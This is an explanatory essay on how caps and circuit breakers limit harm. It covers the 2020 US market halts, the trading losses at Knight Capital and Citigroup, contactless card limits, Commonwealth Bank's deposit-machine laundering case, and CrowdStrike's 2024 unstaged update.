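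### Four halts in ten days

The US rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the index crossed the 7% threshold four times and never reached the 13% one.

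| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA reviewed these events with advisers from large investment and trading firms. The Working Group reported that more than 9,000 securities had stopped trading on time. After each halt, every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes, and volatility soon settled at about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

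Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, was less convinced that the halts were needed. Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Nobody can check either view, because nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt.

The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and took no position on 20% because the index had never come close to it. It argued that prices kept falling after each halt and then reversed at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is reasonable evidence against a magnet effect at 13%, since on March 16 the index came within one percentage point of that threshold and turned back.

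The argument is weaker for the 7% threshold, because a magnet effect would show up in the selling before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, when most of the index's stocks had not yet begun to trade. Prices had fallen sharply overnight, and hardly anyone had time to rush to sell before trading stopped. March 18 was the only one of the four days when the index slid towards the threshold during trading, over about two hours. The index was also down 6.07% at one point on March 11 and recovered without a halt, although a magnet effect should be strong that close to the threshold.

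Studies of trading just before the halts are similarly mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that US traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to trade. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Price movements sped up considerably before the limit, as the magnet effect predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell, whereas the model predicts a surge. The lower volume suggests that the faster price falls came more from buyers stepping back than from sellers hurrying to sell.

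### How much the spacing of thresholds explains

Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) blamed thresholds that were too low and too close together. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the next threshold was six points away and triggered only another 15-minute pause.

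The United States had once made a similar mistake. Until 1998 its thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones index. The first was 250 points in 1988, equal to a 12% fall, but as the index rose, a fall of 250 points became a smaller percentage. By October 27, 1997, the thresholds were 350 and 550 points. The Dow reached the first at 2:36 p.m., when it was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and 24 minutes later the index reached the second, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that both thresholds had been too low, and that setting them so close together and the threat of the market closing might have added to the selling. The exchanges raised them to 10, 20 and 30% the next year, and lowered them to the present levels after the flash crash.

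Neither case isolates the effect of the spacing between thresholds. In 1997 and 2016 the first threshold was low, the second was close behind it, and reaching the second closed the market, but none of this was true in 2020. The model produces a magnet effect with only one threshold, so close spacing cannot be the whole explanation. Chen puts more weight on how a threshold compares with a market's usual movements. Chinese shares are more volatile than American ones, so by this reasoning China needed wider thresholds than the United States, but the ones it chose were narrower.

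The spacing of the thresholds also does little to explain why the CSI 300 fell the first 5%. Falls of that size happen in China without a breaker. On April 7, 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the index fell 7.1%, according to Fortune (2025), enough to close the market under the 2016 rule. Breakers did trip elsewhere in Asia that day, including in Taiwan's stock market and, as BNN Bloomberg's *Trading halts in focus as tariff tensions spark market swings in Asia* (2025) reported, in Japanese and South Korean futures. However, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of the two days in 2016, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility in a market dominated by individual investors.

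South Korea has recently halted trading far more often than China or the United States. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, falls more than 8%. On November 6, 2026, trading stopped three minutes after the market opened, and The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted it as the tenth halt of the year.

Korea also has a milder limit, the *sidecar*, which stops orders from automated trading programs for five minutes after share index futures have moved 5%. On July 28 and 29, sidecars tripped in early trading, and prices kept falling until they set off the market-wide halt. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) quotes critics who suspect that investors rush to place orders before a sidecar and that unfilled orders pile up during it. But the KOSPI had 49 sidecars by late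 September, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026), and no more than about nine market-wide halts. The comparison is rough because some of those sidecars came when prices were rising. Still, some 40 of them did not lead to a market-wide halt, although the two limits are only about three percentage points apart. A likely reason is that people can still place ordinary orders during a sidecar, and even the market-wide halt lasts only 20 minutes.

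### Limits that people can see coming

People who know where a limit lies will take it into account before it takes effect. This weakens the limit when being stopped would hurt them and they can avoid it by acting earlier. A shareholder who fears being locked in overnight can sell five minutes sooner, and the breaker does not restrict how much anyone sells before it trips. A cumulative cap is harder to evade this way, because someone who may withdraw $500 a day can reach the limit sooner by hurrying but still gets only $500. A faulty program that keeps repeating an order does not take the limit into account, so the limit gives it no incentive to speed up.

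Anticipation also makes it hard to set a limit from past records. Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a breaker existed will understate how often it trips, especially if the threshold is tight, because traders at the time had no halt to fear. A secret threshold would remove the reason to rush at a particular price, but investors would have to guess when they might be locked in. Winkelmann (2025), in a study of E-Mini futures, describes a trade-off between the benefits of simple, transparent rules and the delayed prices and bad incentives they bring. Chen and colleagues would have regulators look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. Sellers would find such signs harder to anticipate than a 5% fall.

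## Order limits inside trading firms: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Exchange halts react to prices, so they begin only after harmful orders have reached the market. A broker can block an order before it leaves the firm, and US rules have required brokers to do so since 2011. Knight Capital had several limits in 2012, but none could stop a faulty program, and the firm lost more than $460 million. At Citigroup in 2022, limits blocked more than half of a mistaken $444 billion sale. A trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

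### The Market Access Rule

Some brokers used to let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

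The rule, officially Rule 15c3-5, covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, including when it trades with its own money. The broker must set a cumulative credit threshold for each customer and a cumulative capital threshold for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed either one. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. All these checks must be automatic and happen before the order leaves the firm.

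One commenter wanted only completed trades to count towards the thresholds. The SEC required brokers to count orders as soon as they enter them, because a fast program can create a large exposure in a short time. It did allow brokers to count orders at less than their full value if they could show with reliable models that many would never lead to a trade.

A broker may divide a customer's threshold among several exchanges, but the exchange limits may not add up to more than that threshold. With a threshold of $1 million and five exchanges, each exchange can have a limit of $200,000. The broker may not raise one limit because the customer has not used another. This keeps the total within the threshold, but it blocks some orders that a single shared limit would allow.

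### An old program on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of US share trading. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a SMARS function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete, so the count worked as a cumulative cap. In 2005 Knight moved the count to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

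In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that activates a function. From July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The installation resembled a staged rollout, but the early stages could not reveal the fault because there were no orders for the new program until it started.

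When the market opened that morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted completed trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

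### Why Knight's limits did nothing

Knight checked for erroneous orders in three systems, but all three checks took place before orders reached the router, when there were only 212 ordinary orders to check. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have found thousands of trades for each customer order.

A price cap kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the router received them. It did not apply to orders, such as these 212, that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. It also limited only the price, so it would not have stopped the router from repeatedly buying the same stock at prices within the range.

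The unwanted trades collected in an account for positions that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so the router kept sending them after the account exceeded the limit. Some trading groups also had position limits, but these counted only completed trades. Knight already had hard limits elsewhere, as certain strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

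Knight relied on people watching a screen to monitor positions across the firm. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the opening. But the screen gave no alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to remember them. Its figures were also late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account combined trades from several sources, which made it hard to see where the new positions came from.

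The earliest warning came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of employees. It sent 97 messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing a recent change is often sensible, but the older code on those servers still contained Power Peg, and new orders now activated it there too. This raised N in the formula from the first section from one to eight. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody had found the cause.

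### What a connected limit would have saved

Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion) in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than a second.

The final loss was about 7% of the positions. At that rate, positions of $2 million would have lost about $140,000. If the block had taken effect after ten seconds, the positions would have grown to about $27 million and the loss to just under $2 million.

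This account also received trades from ordinary business, so a hard limit of $2 million might have been too tight and interrupted legitimate trading. But a limit of $200 million would have prevented nearly as much of the loss. Knight would have reached it after 81 seconds and lost about $14 million, 3% of its actual loss. These estimates assume that the positions grew steadily and that the loss was proportional to their size. The loss estimate is probably too high, because a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

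Knight's compliance staff had concluded before the accident that the firm met the Market Access Rule. Their review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

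Knight Capital put its trading losses from August 1 at $457.6 million. It raised $400 million from investors within a week to survive and merged with another trading firm in 2013. It also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Limits set too high or switched off

Connecting a limit to the order system does not help if the limit is far too high. Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares on a typical day, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million, equal to more than 60 days of trading. In another case, described by Fortune (2016), its limit would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. A trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares might not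 go through and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first, and the share price collapsed in less than a second.

People can also switch off a limit that works. On August 20, 2013, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent out about 16,000 options orders, all priced at $1. Goldman's circuit breakers blocked outgoing orders when messages became too frequent, but an employee lifted several of them, according to the SEC (2015). *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reported that the employee believed he had the authority to do so and that nobody objected. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening, though exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

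### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one field for a dollar amount and another for a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field, entering the right number in the wrong unit, as at Bithumb. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

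The trader did check the basket's value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, but looked only at a field showing the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms. The trader could dismiss all the others at once without reading them, and did. One of the dismissed warnings concerned the basket's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. A final window showed the correct remaining total, about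 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Left after rejections for missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Still able to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion, or 56% of the basket, by rejecting any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. But 349 orders just below $2 billion each would total almost $700 billion, so these transaction caps could have let through more than the whole mistaken basket. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which was nearly 70 times the intended sale but would still have stopped the entire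 order.

The sales algorithm the trader had chosen prevented a much larger loss. It acted as a rate limit by dividing each order into small pieces and selling them over the rest of the day. Algorithms of this type follow the historical pattern of trading volume, so their own sales do not make them sell faster, unlike the algorithm in the flash crash of 2010. Once trading began, other automatic controls suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders for reasons such as the system sending orders too quickly.

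One of these controls suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

The monitoring teams did not stop the sale. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The desk's staff were calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the sale ended and followed up four hours later.

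The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 a.m. while checking the firm's positions, and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold 24 times the intended amount. European share prices outside Britain had briefly fallen to just over 4% below their previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Within two weeks it added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, lowered the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. The single-stock limit alone would have allowed 349 orders to total $87 billion.

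In an earlier accident at Citigroup, staff got around a transaction cap without meaning any harm. In May 2018 the firm tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders, and sent one of them before the closing auction ended. Without the matching sale, the purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting the purchase was a normal way to comply with the exchange's limit, which applied to each order but not to the total.

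### Supervision since 2022

The flash crash of 2022 led European regulators to review how trading firms check their orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reported in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that most firms had such checks, but that they varied in quality and were not always robust. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and warnings as strongly recommended.

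Similar gaps still appear in the United States. Until July 2025, the broker TD Securities had no adequate system for reviewing cases where traders overrode warnings, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Nasdaq Texas fined the firm $85,000. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* adds that a predecessor firm had not applied its price limit to orders that clients changed electronically after submitting them.

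## Caps on card payments and cash deposits

Contactless bank cards have a cap on the total as well as on each transaction, which Citigroup's London desk lacked in 2022. A thief with a stolen British card can usually take no more than a few hundred pounds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia capped each cash deposit at its machines but not the number of deposits, and criminals used the machines to launder millions of dollars.

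### What a thief can take from one card

Card payments in Britain and the European Union normally need two proofs that the customer is genuine, such as the card and a PIN. A contactless payment needs only the card, so anyone who finds or steals it can pay. Regulators therefore limited these payments. Until March 2026, a British customer could pay at most £100 per tap, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025). The customer also had to enter a PIN after spending more than £300 by tapping, or making more than five taps, since last entering it. The equivalent EU limits were €50 per tap, and €150 or five taps between PINs.

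Banks could count either money or taps, but not both, as the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains. The choice affects the most a thief can take:

bank counts money: £300

bank counts taps: 5 × £100 = £500

In the EU, the same calculation gives €150 or €250. These figures assume that the owner entered the PIN just before losing the card. If the owner has since spent £220 by tapping, and the bank limits the total spent rather than the number of taps, the thief can spend only £80.

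The count resets only when someone enters the PIN, so a thief can't get around it by waiting until the next day, as they could with a daily cap. Either the card's chip or the bank's system can keep the count.

Banks may exempt fares and parking fees at unattended machines, and those payments do not count towards the limit. The limit also applies to each card separately, so a thief with four stolen cards can spend up to £1,200 even if every bank caps the total spent rather than the number of payments.

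Contactless fraud on lost and stolen cards came to £41.5 million in Britain in 2023, or about 28 pence for each of the country's 149 million contactless cards, according to industry figures that the FCA cites. This was 19% more than in 2022, but less than 6% of the £708.7 million lost to unauthorized payment fraud of all kinds. Fraud was also a smaller share of spending for contactless payments than for cards overall. Owners who report missing cards and banks that block suspicious payments also help keep losses down, but the limits still apply when the owner has not noticed the card is missing and the payments look normal.

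### Britain lets banks choose

On March 19, 2026, the FCA removed the fixed limits on contactless payments. Banks may now accept a payment of any size without a PIN, provided they have reasonably judged the risk of fraud to be low.

The limit per tap had risen from £10 in 2007 to £100 in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *UK contactless card payment limits could be unlimited*. Before deciding to remove it, the FCA asked for views on raising it to £200, with a cumulative limit of £2,000 or ten taps. Doubling only the limit per tap would have kept the most a thief could spend at £300 where the bank limits total spending, but raised it to £1,000 where the bank limits the number of taps. Raising the cumulative limit as well would have increased it to £2,000 in both cases.

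The FCA argued that prices had risen since 2021 and that banks had become better at detecting fraud. Phone payments already avoid the limits because the owner approves them with a code or a fingerprint. The government had asked regulators to help the economy grow, and the FCA expected quicker payments to contribute. The FCA left the refund rules unchanged. A bank must still repay a customer whose card a thief has used, with some exceptions such as fraud by the customer, so a bank that sets its limit too high bears the resulting losses.

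Of the members of the public who responded, 84% opposed the plan, and many expected more fraud. The FCA replied that most banks were likely to keep their limits for now, and that it would monitor fraud and act if it rose. UK Finance, the banking industry body, also told customers that most would see no immediate change.

The rules no longer cap how much a thief can take from a British card, so the maximum now depends on the bank. The FCA encourages banks to let customers set lower limits, and most big high street banks allow this. But fewer than 1% of the customers who could change their limit have done so, so the bank's standard limit determines the maximum loss for almost everyone.

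### Many deposits under $10,000

Commonwealth Bank introduced its Intelligent Deposit Machines in May 2012. They counted cash and credited it instantly, so the account holder could send it abroad straight away. AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering law, sued the bank in 2017. According to AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017), a machine could count up to 200 notes at a time, so the largest possible deposit was $20,000 in hundred-dollar notes. (Amounts from here on are in Australian dollars.) The bank set no limit on the number of deposits per day, so a person could pay in $200,000 in one day by making ten deposits.

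Launderers mostly kept their deposits below $10,000, because banks must report every cash transaction of that amount or more to AUSTRAC. Splitting a sum to stay below a threshold is called *structuring*. Twenty-five deposits of $8,000 add up to $200,000, but none of them is large enough to require a report.

Australian law makes it a crime in itself to structure transactions, which means arranging them with the sole or dominant purpose of avoiding a report. A shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 of takings every evening is doing nothing wrong, because the offence depends on the purpose, not the amount. Banks must also report suspicious activity whatever the sum, and a long series of deposits just under $10,000 is suspicious.

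AUSTRAC alleged that one syndicate deposited $20.6 million in eight months through 30 accounts, 29 of them in false names. Of its 2,525 deposits, 2,462 were under $10,000, and the average was about $8,200. Almost all the money then went overseas. Two men received prison sentences, one of more than five years and the other of more than six.

### Missing reports and slow responses

The bank's automatic reporting program found large deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to fix an error message on its online banking site, but nobody added it to the search. The bank admitted in a statement of facts attached to *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) that it therefore failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering deposits worth $624.7 million. These were about 95% of the reports due on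 the machines' large deposits over almost three years. The bank discovered the error in August 2015, after AUSTRAC asked about two deposits for which it could find no reports.

The syndicate had therefore been splitting its cash to avoid reports that the bank was mostly failing to send. The bank's monitoring software flagged the splitting, and on April 14, 2015 the bank told AUSTRAC about 16 suspicious accounts. But the machines kept accepting cash, and according to AUSTRAC, another $9.24 million went into 15 of those accounts by the end of June.

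Even when the bank decided to close an account, it gave the customer 30 days' notice, and it admitted that laundering continued during that period in 20 cases. Another error had disrupted the automatic monitoring of 778,370 accounts, because the field showing whether an account was personal or commercial was blank.

In *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia approved a $700 million penalty that the bank and AUSTRAC had agreed on. AUSTRAC had said this would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history. The penalty included $125 million for the late reports and $180 million for failing to properly assess and control the machines' risks. The judge found that none of the breaches was deliberate. AUSTRAC had alleged further breaches, which the bank denied and AUSTRAC did not pursue.

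### What a daily limit could have stopped

The bank introduced its first daily limit in November 2017, more than five years after it introduced the first machines. The limit allowed deposits of up to $20,000 a day into personal accounts with one of the bank's own cards. A depositor could still exceed it by using several cards, a card from another bank, or a business account. In April 2018 the bank changed the limit to $10,000 a day for each account, whichever card the depositor used, with a higher limit for some business customers.

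Commonwealth Bank accepted that earlier daily limits would have disrupted laundering by drug syndicates. AUSTRAC's figures give an idea of how much. On June 30, 2015 the syndicate sent $897,709 to Hong Kong from 14 accounts, all of it from cash deposited that day and the day before. With the 2018 limit, the most it could have deposited in those accounts in two days is

14 accounts × $10,000 × 2 days = $280,000

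so the limit would have blocked more than two-thirds of the money.

Over a longer period, the same limit looks much weaker. From April 14 to June 30, the 15 accounts that received $9.24 million could have taken in

15 accounts × $10,000 × 78 days = $11.7 million

without exceeding it. A patient syndicate could have deposited the whole amount by using each account about four days in five. That would have required more planning and more trips to the machines, and given the bank and the police more time to act. But the limit would not have capped the total, because it reset every day.

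The syndicate could also have opened more accounts. On July 1, 2015, the police asked the bank to stop withdrawals from 19 accounts. According to AUSTRAC, the syndicate laundered another $4.78 million by late August through 11 new accounts it had opened online in false names.

### Choosing what to count

The bank's successive limits differed in size and in what they counted. Every cap needs a unit to count, and people who want to exceed the cap will look for ways to get more of those units.

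| What the cap applies to | Example | How to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Each transaction | 200 notes per deposit | Make more deposits |
| Each card | The bank's limit of 2017 | Use more cards |
| Each account | The bank's limit of 2018 | Open more accounts |
| Each person | One limit across all of a customer's accounts | Use false names or recruit other people |
| The whole system | One limit for all customers together | Splitting does not help |

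Payment limits for AI agents involve the same choice, as do limits on AI services whose users can open many accounts.

A limit per person works against structuring only if the bank can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose the bank had limited each customer to $10,000 a day across all accounts. If it had known that two people controlled the syndicate's 30 accounts, they could have deposited $20,000 a day. But 29 of the accounts were in false names, so the bank would have counted 30 customers and allowed $300,000 a day, the same total as with a $10,000 limit per account.

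Many of these accounts had passed an identity check. The bank reported to AUSTRAC in April 2015 that most of the 16 suspicious accounts had been opened electronically, and that the customers had given the card number of a driver's licence instead of the licence number. The machines made it even harder to count deposits by person, because people could deposit cash anonymously. Better checks would not stop a syndicate from recruiting real people, although each recruit costs money and may talk to the police. A limit at one bank also does not cover what the same person deposits at another.

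A cap on the whole system does not depend on knowing who each customer is, but it can easily block honest customers. The 16 suspicious accounts received $14.3 million in the first half of 2015, equivalent to about 0.25% of the roughly $5.81 billion that people deposited through the machines in the first half of 2016. No limit on total deposits could have stopped the syndicate without also turning away many shopkeepers.

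System-wide limits are more useful when they measure the harm itself. For example, an FCA rule lets banks skip the second proof of identity for larger online payments that look safe, as long as their overall fraud rate stays below a reference rate. A bank that exceeds the rate must notify the FCA and stop using the exemption until its fraud rate has fallen. Thieves cannot get around this by spreading their purchases over many cards, because every fraud counts towards the bank's total. In its guidance for the new contactless rules, the FCA tells banks to consider their overall fraud rate but does not set a similar automatic cutoff.

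The method depends on detecting the harm. Cardholders usually complain when money disappears from their account, but successful laundering costs customers nothing. A low measured rate of laundering could therefore mean that little occurred or that the bank missed most of it.

### Who pays for what the cap lets through

A per-card limit works well for contactless payments because a thief cannot make more copies of the victim's card or reset the count without the PIN. The bank that sets the limit also has to refund most of the losses below it, so it has a reason to weigh what it would gain from quicker payments under a higher limit against the cost of the additional fraud.

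Commonwealth Bank had no such incentive with its deposit machines. It charged $22 for each transfer overseas and earned $11,066 from the syndicate's 503 transfers, according to AUSTRAC. The harm fell on other people, since the laundered money included the proceeds of smuggled drugs and firearms. Until AUSTRAC sued, a daily limit would mainly have meant extra work for the bank and inconvenience for its customers. In October 2017, two months after the lawsuit began, the bank decided to introduce one.

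## Staged rollouts of software and driverless cars

A staged rollout limits how many systems receive a fault, which is N in the formula from the first section, while a cap on payments or deposits limits what each faulty system can do. The security company CrowdStrike released its program code in stages but sent one kind of data file to all customers at once, and in July 2024 such a file crashed about 8.5 million computers. At Google Cloud a year later, faulty code passed through every stage without failing. Waymo applies a similar idea to driverless taxis, introducing them to new areas and types of road step by step.

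### How a staged rollout works

Engineers call the first small group the *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how a company installs the new version on a small part of its system and keeps the rest on the old version for comparison. For a set period, the company measures things that users would notice, such as the share of requests that fail and how long the others take. If the new version does clearly worse, software can automatically restore the old one. Otherwise the update goes to a larger group, and the process repeats until everyone has it.

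In Google's example, an update makes 20% of requests fail. If a canary release sends only 5% of traffic to the new version, 1% of all requests fail (5% × 20%), even if engineers notice the fault no sooner. New programs and new settings trigger most of Google's incidents, so limiting their initial reach addresses a common cause. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

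A staged rollout caps the harm only if the fault appears in the first group during the waiting period and can be undone there. In such a rollout, a company with a million machines might send an update to 1% of them, wait two hours, extend it to 10%, wait another six hours, and then send it to the rest.

| Time from installation until the fault appears | Machines with the update by then |
|---|---|
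| 10 minutes | 10,000 |
| 3 hours | 100,000 |
| 9 hours | 1,000,000 |

The first group also has to contain a machine on which the fault occurs. If a fault affects a fraction p of all machines, the chance that a random group of n machines includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 machines, which is a lot to expose to an untested update. But a fault this rare would affect only about 100 of the company's million machines. The dangerous faults are absent from the first group but common later. Some appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour will not reveal them.

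### CrowdStrike's unstaged file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, CrowdStrike sent files of "Rapid Response Content", which list patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for.

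CrowdStrike regarded these files as settings rather than code, and it wanted to respond quickly to new attack methods. It therefore sent them to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day, as its senior vice president Adam Meyers told a U.S. House subcommittee. The files did go through an automatic check before release.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February 2024 version of the company's sensor, which introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first four rules of this type, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific criterion in that field. The program that checked the rule was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values, so it approved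 the rule. The sensor then tried to read the value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

The code containing the error had therefore already been through a staged rollout. It could not reveal the error because no rule used the 21st field yet, much as Knight's early installations had no orders to handle. Only releasing the rule itself in stages would have helped.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest US companies, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), and many of them ran critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 others, hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted emergency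 call centers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others had stored it on disk, and the sensor read it again when they restarted.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code there cannot fail and restart like an ordinary application, so an error crashes the whole computer. Security companies accept this risk because software in the kernel can monitor the whole machine and is harder for an attacker to switch off. CrowdStrike also loads its kernel software early in startup, before malware can start, so an affected computer could crash again before it had time to download the corrected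 file.

At first, each of the 8.5 million machines needed to be repaired by hand. A congressman from Mississippi said at the hearing that rural businesses might have waited days for a technician. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and Meyers said that these accounted for most of the recovery. By July 29, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

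### What a first stage would have saved

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that received it, the fault would have reached

1% × 8,500,000 = 85,000 computers

A staged rollout could easily have caught this fault. A computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common kind of communication between programs, so a short wait would have been enough to expose it. A trial on CrowdStrike's own Windows computers would probably have revealed the problem before any customer received the file.

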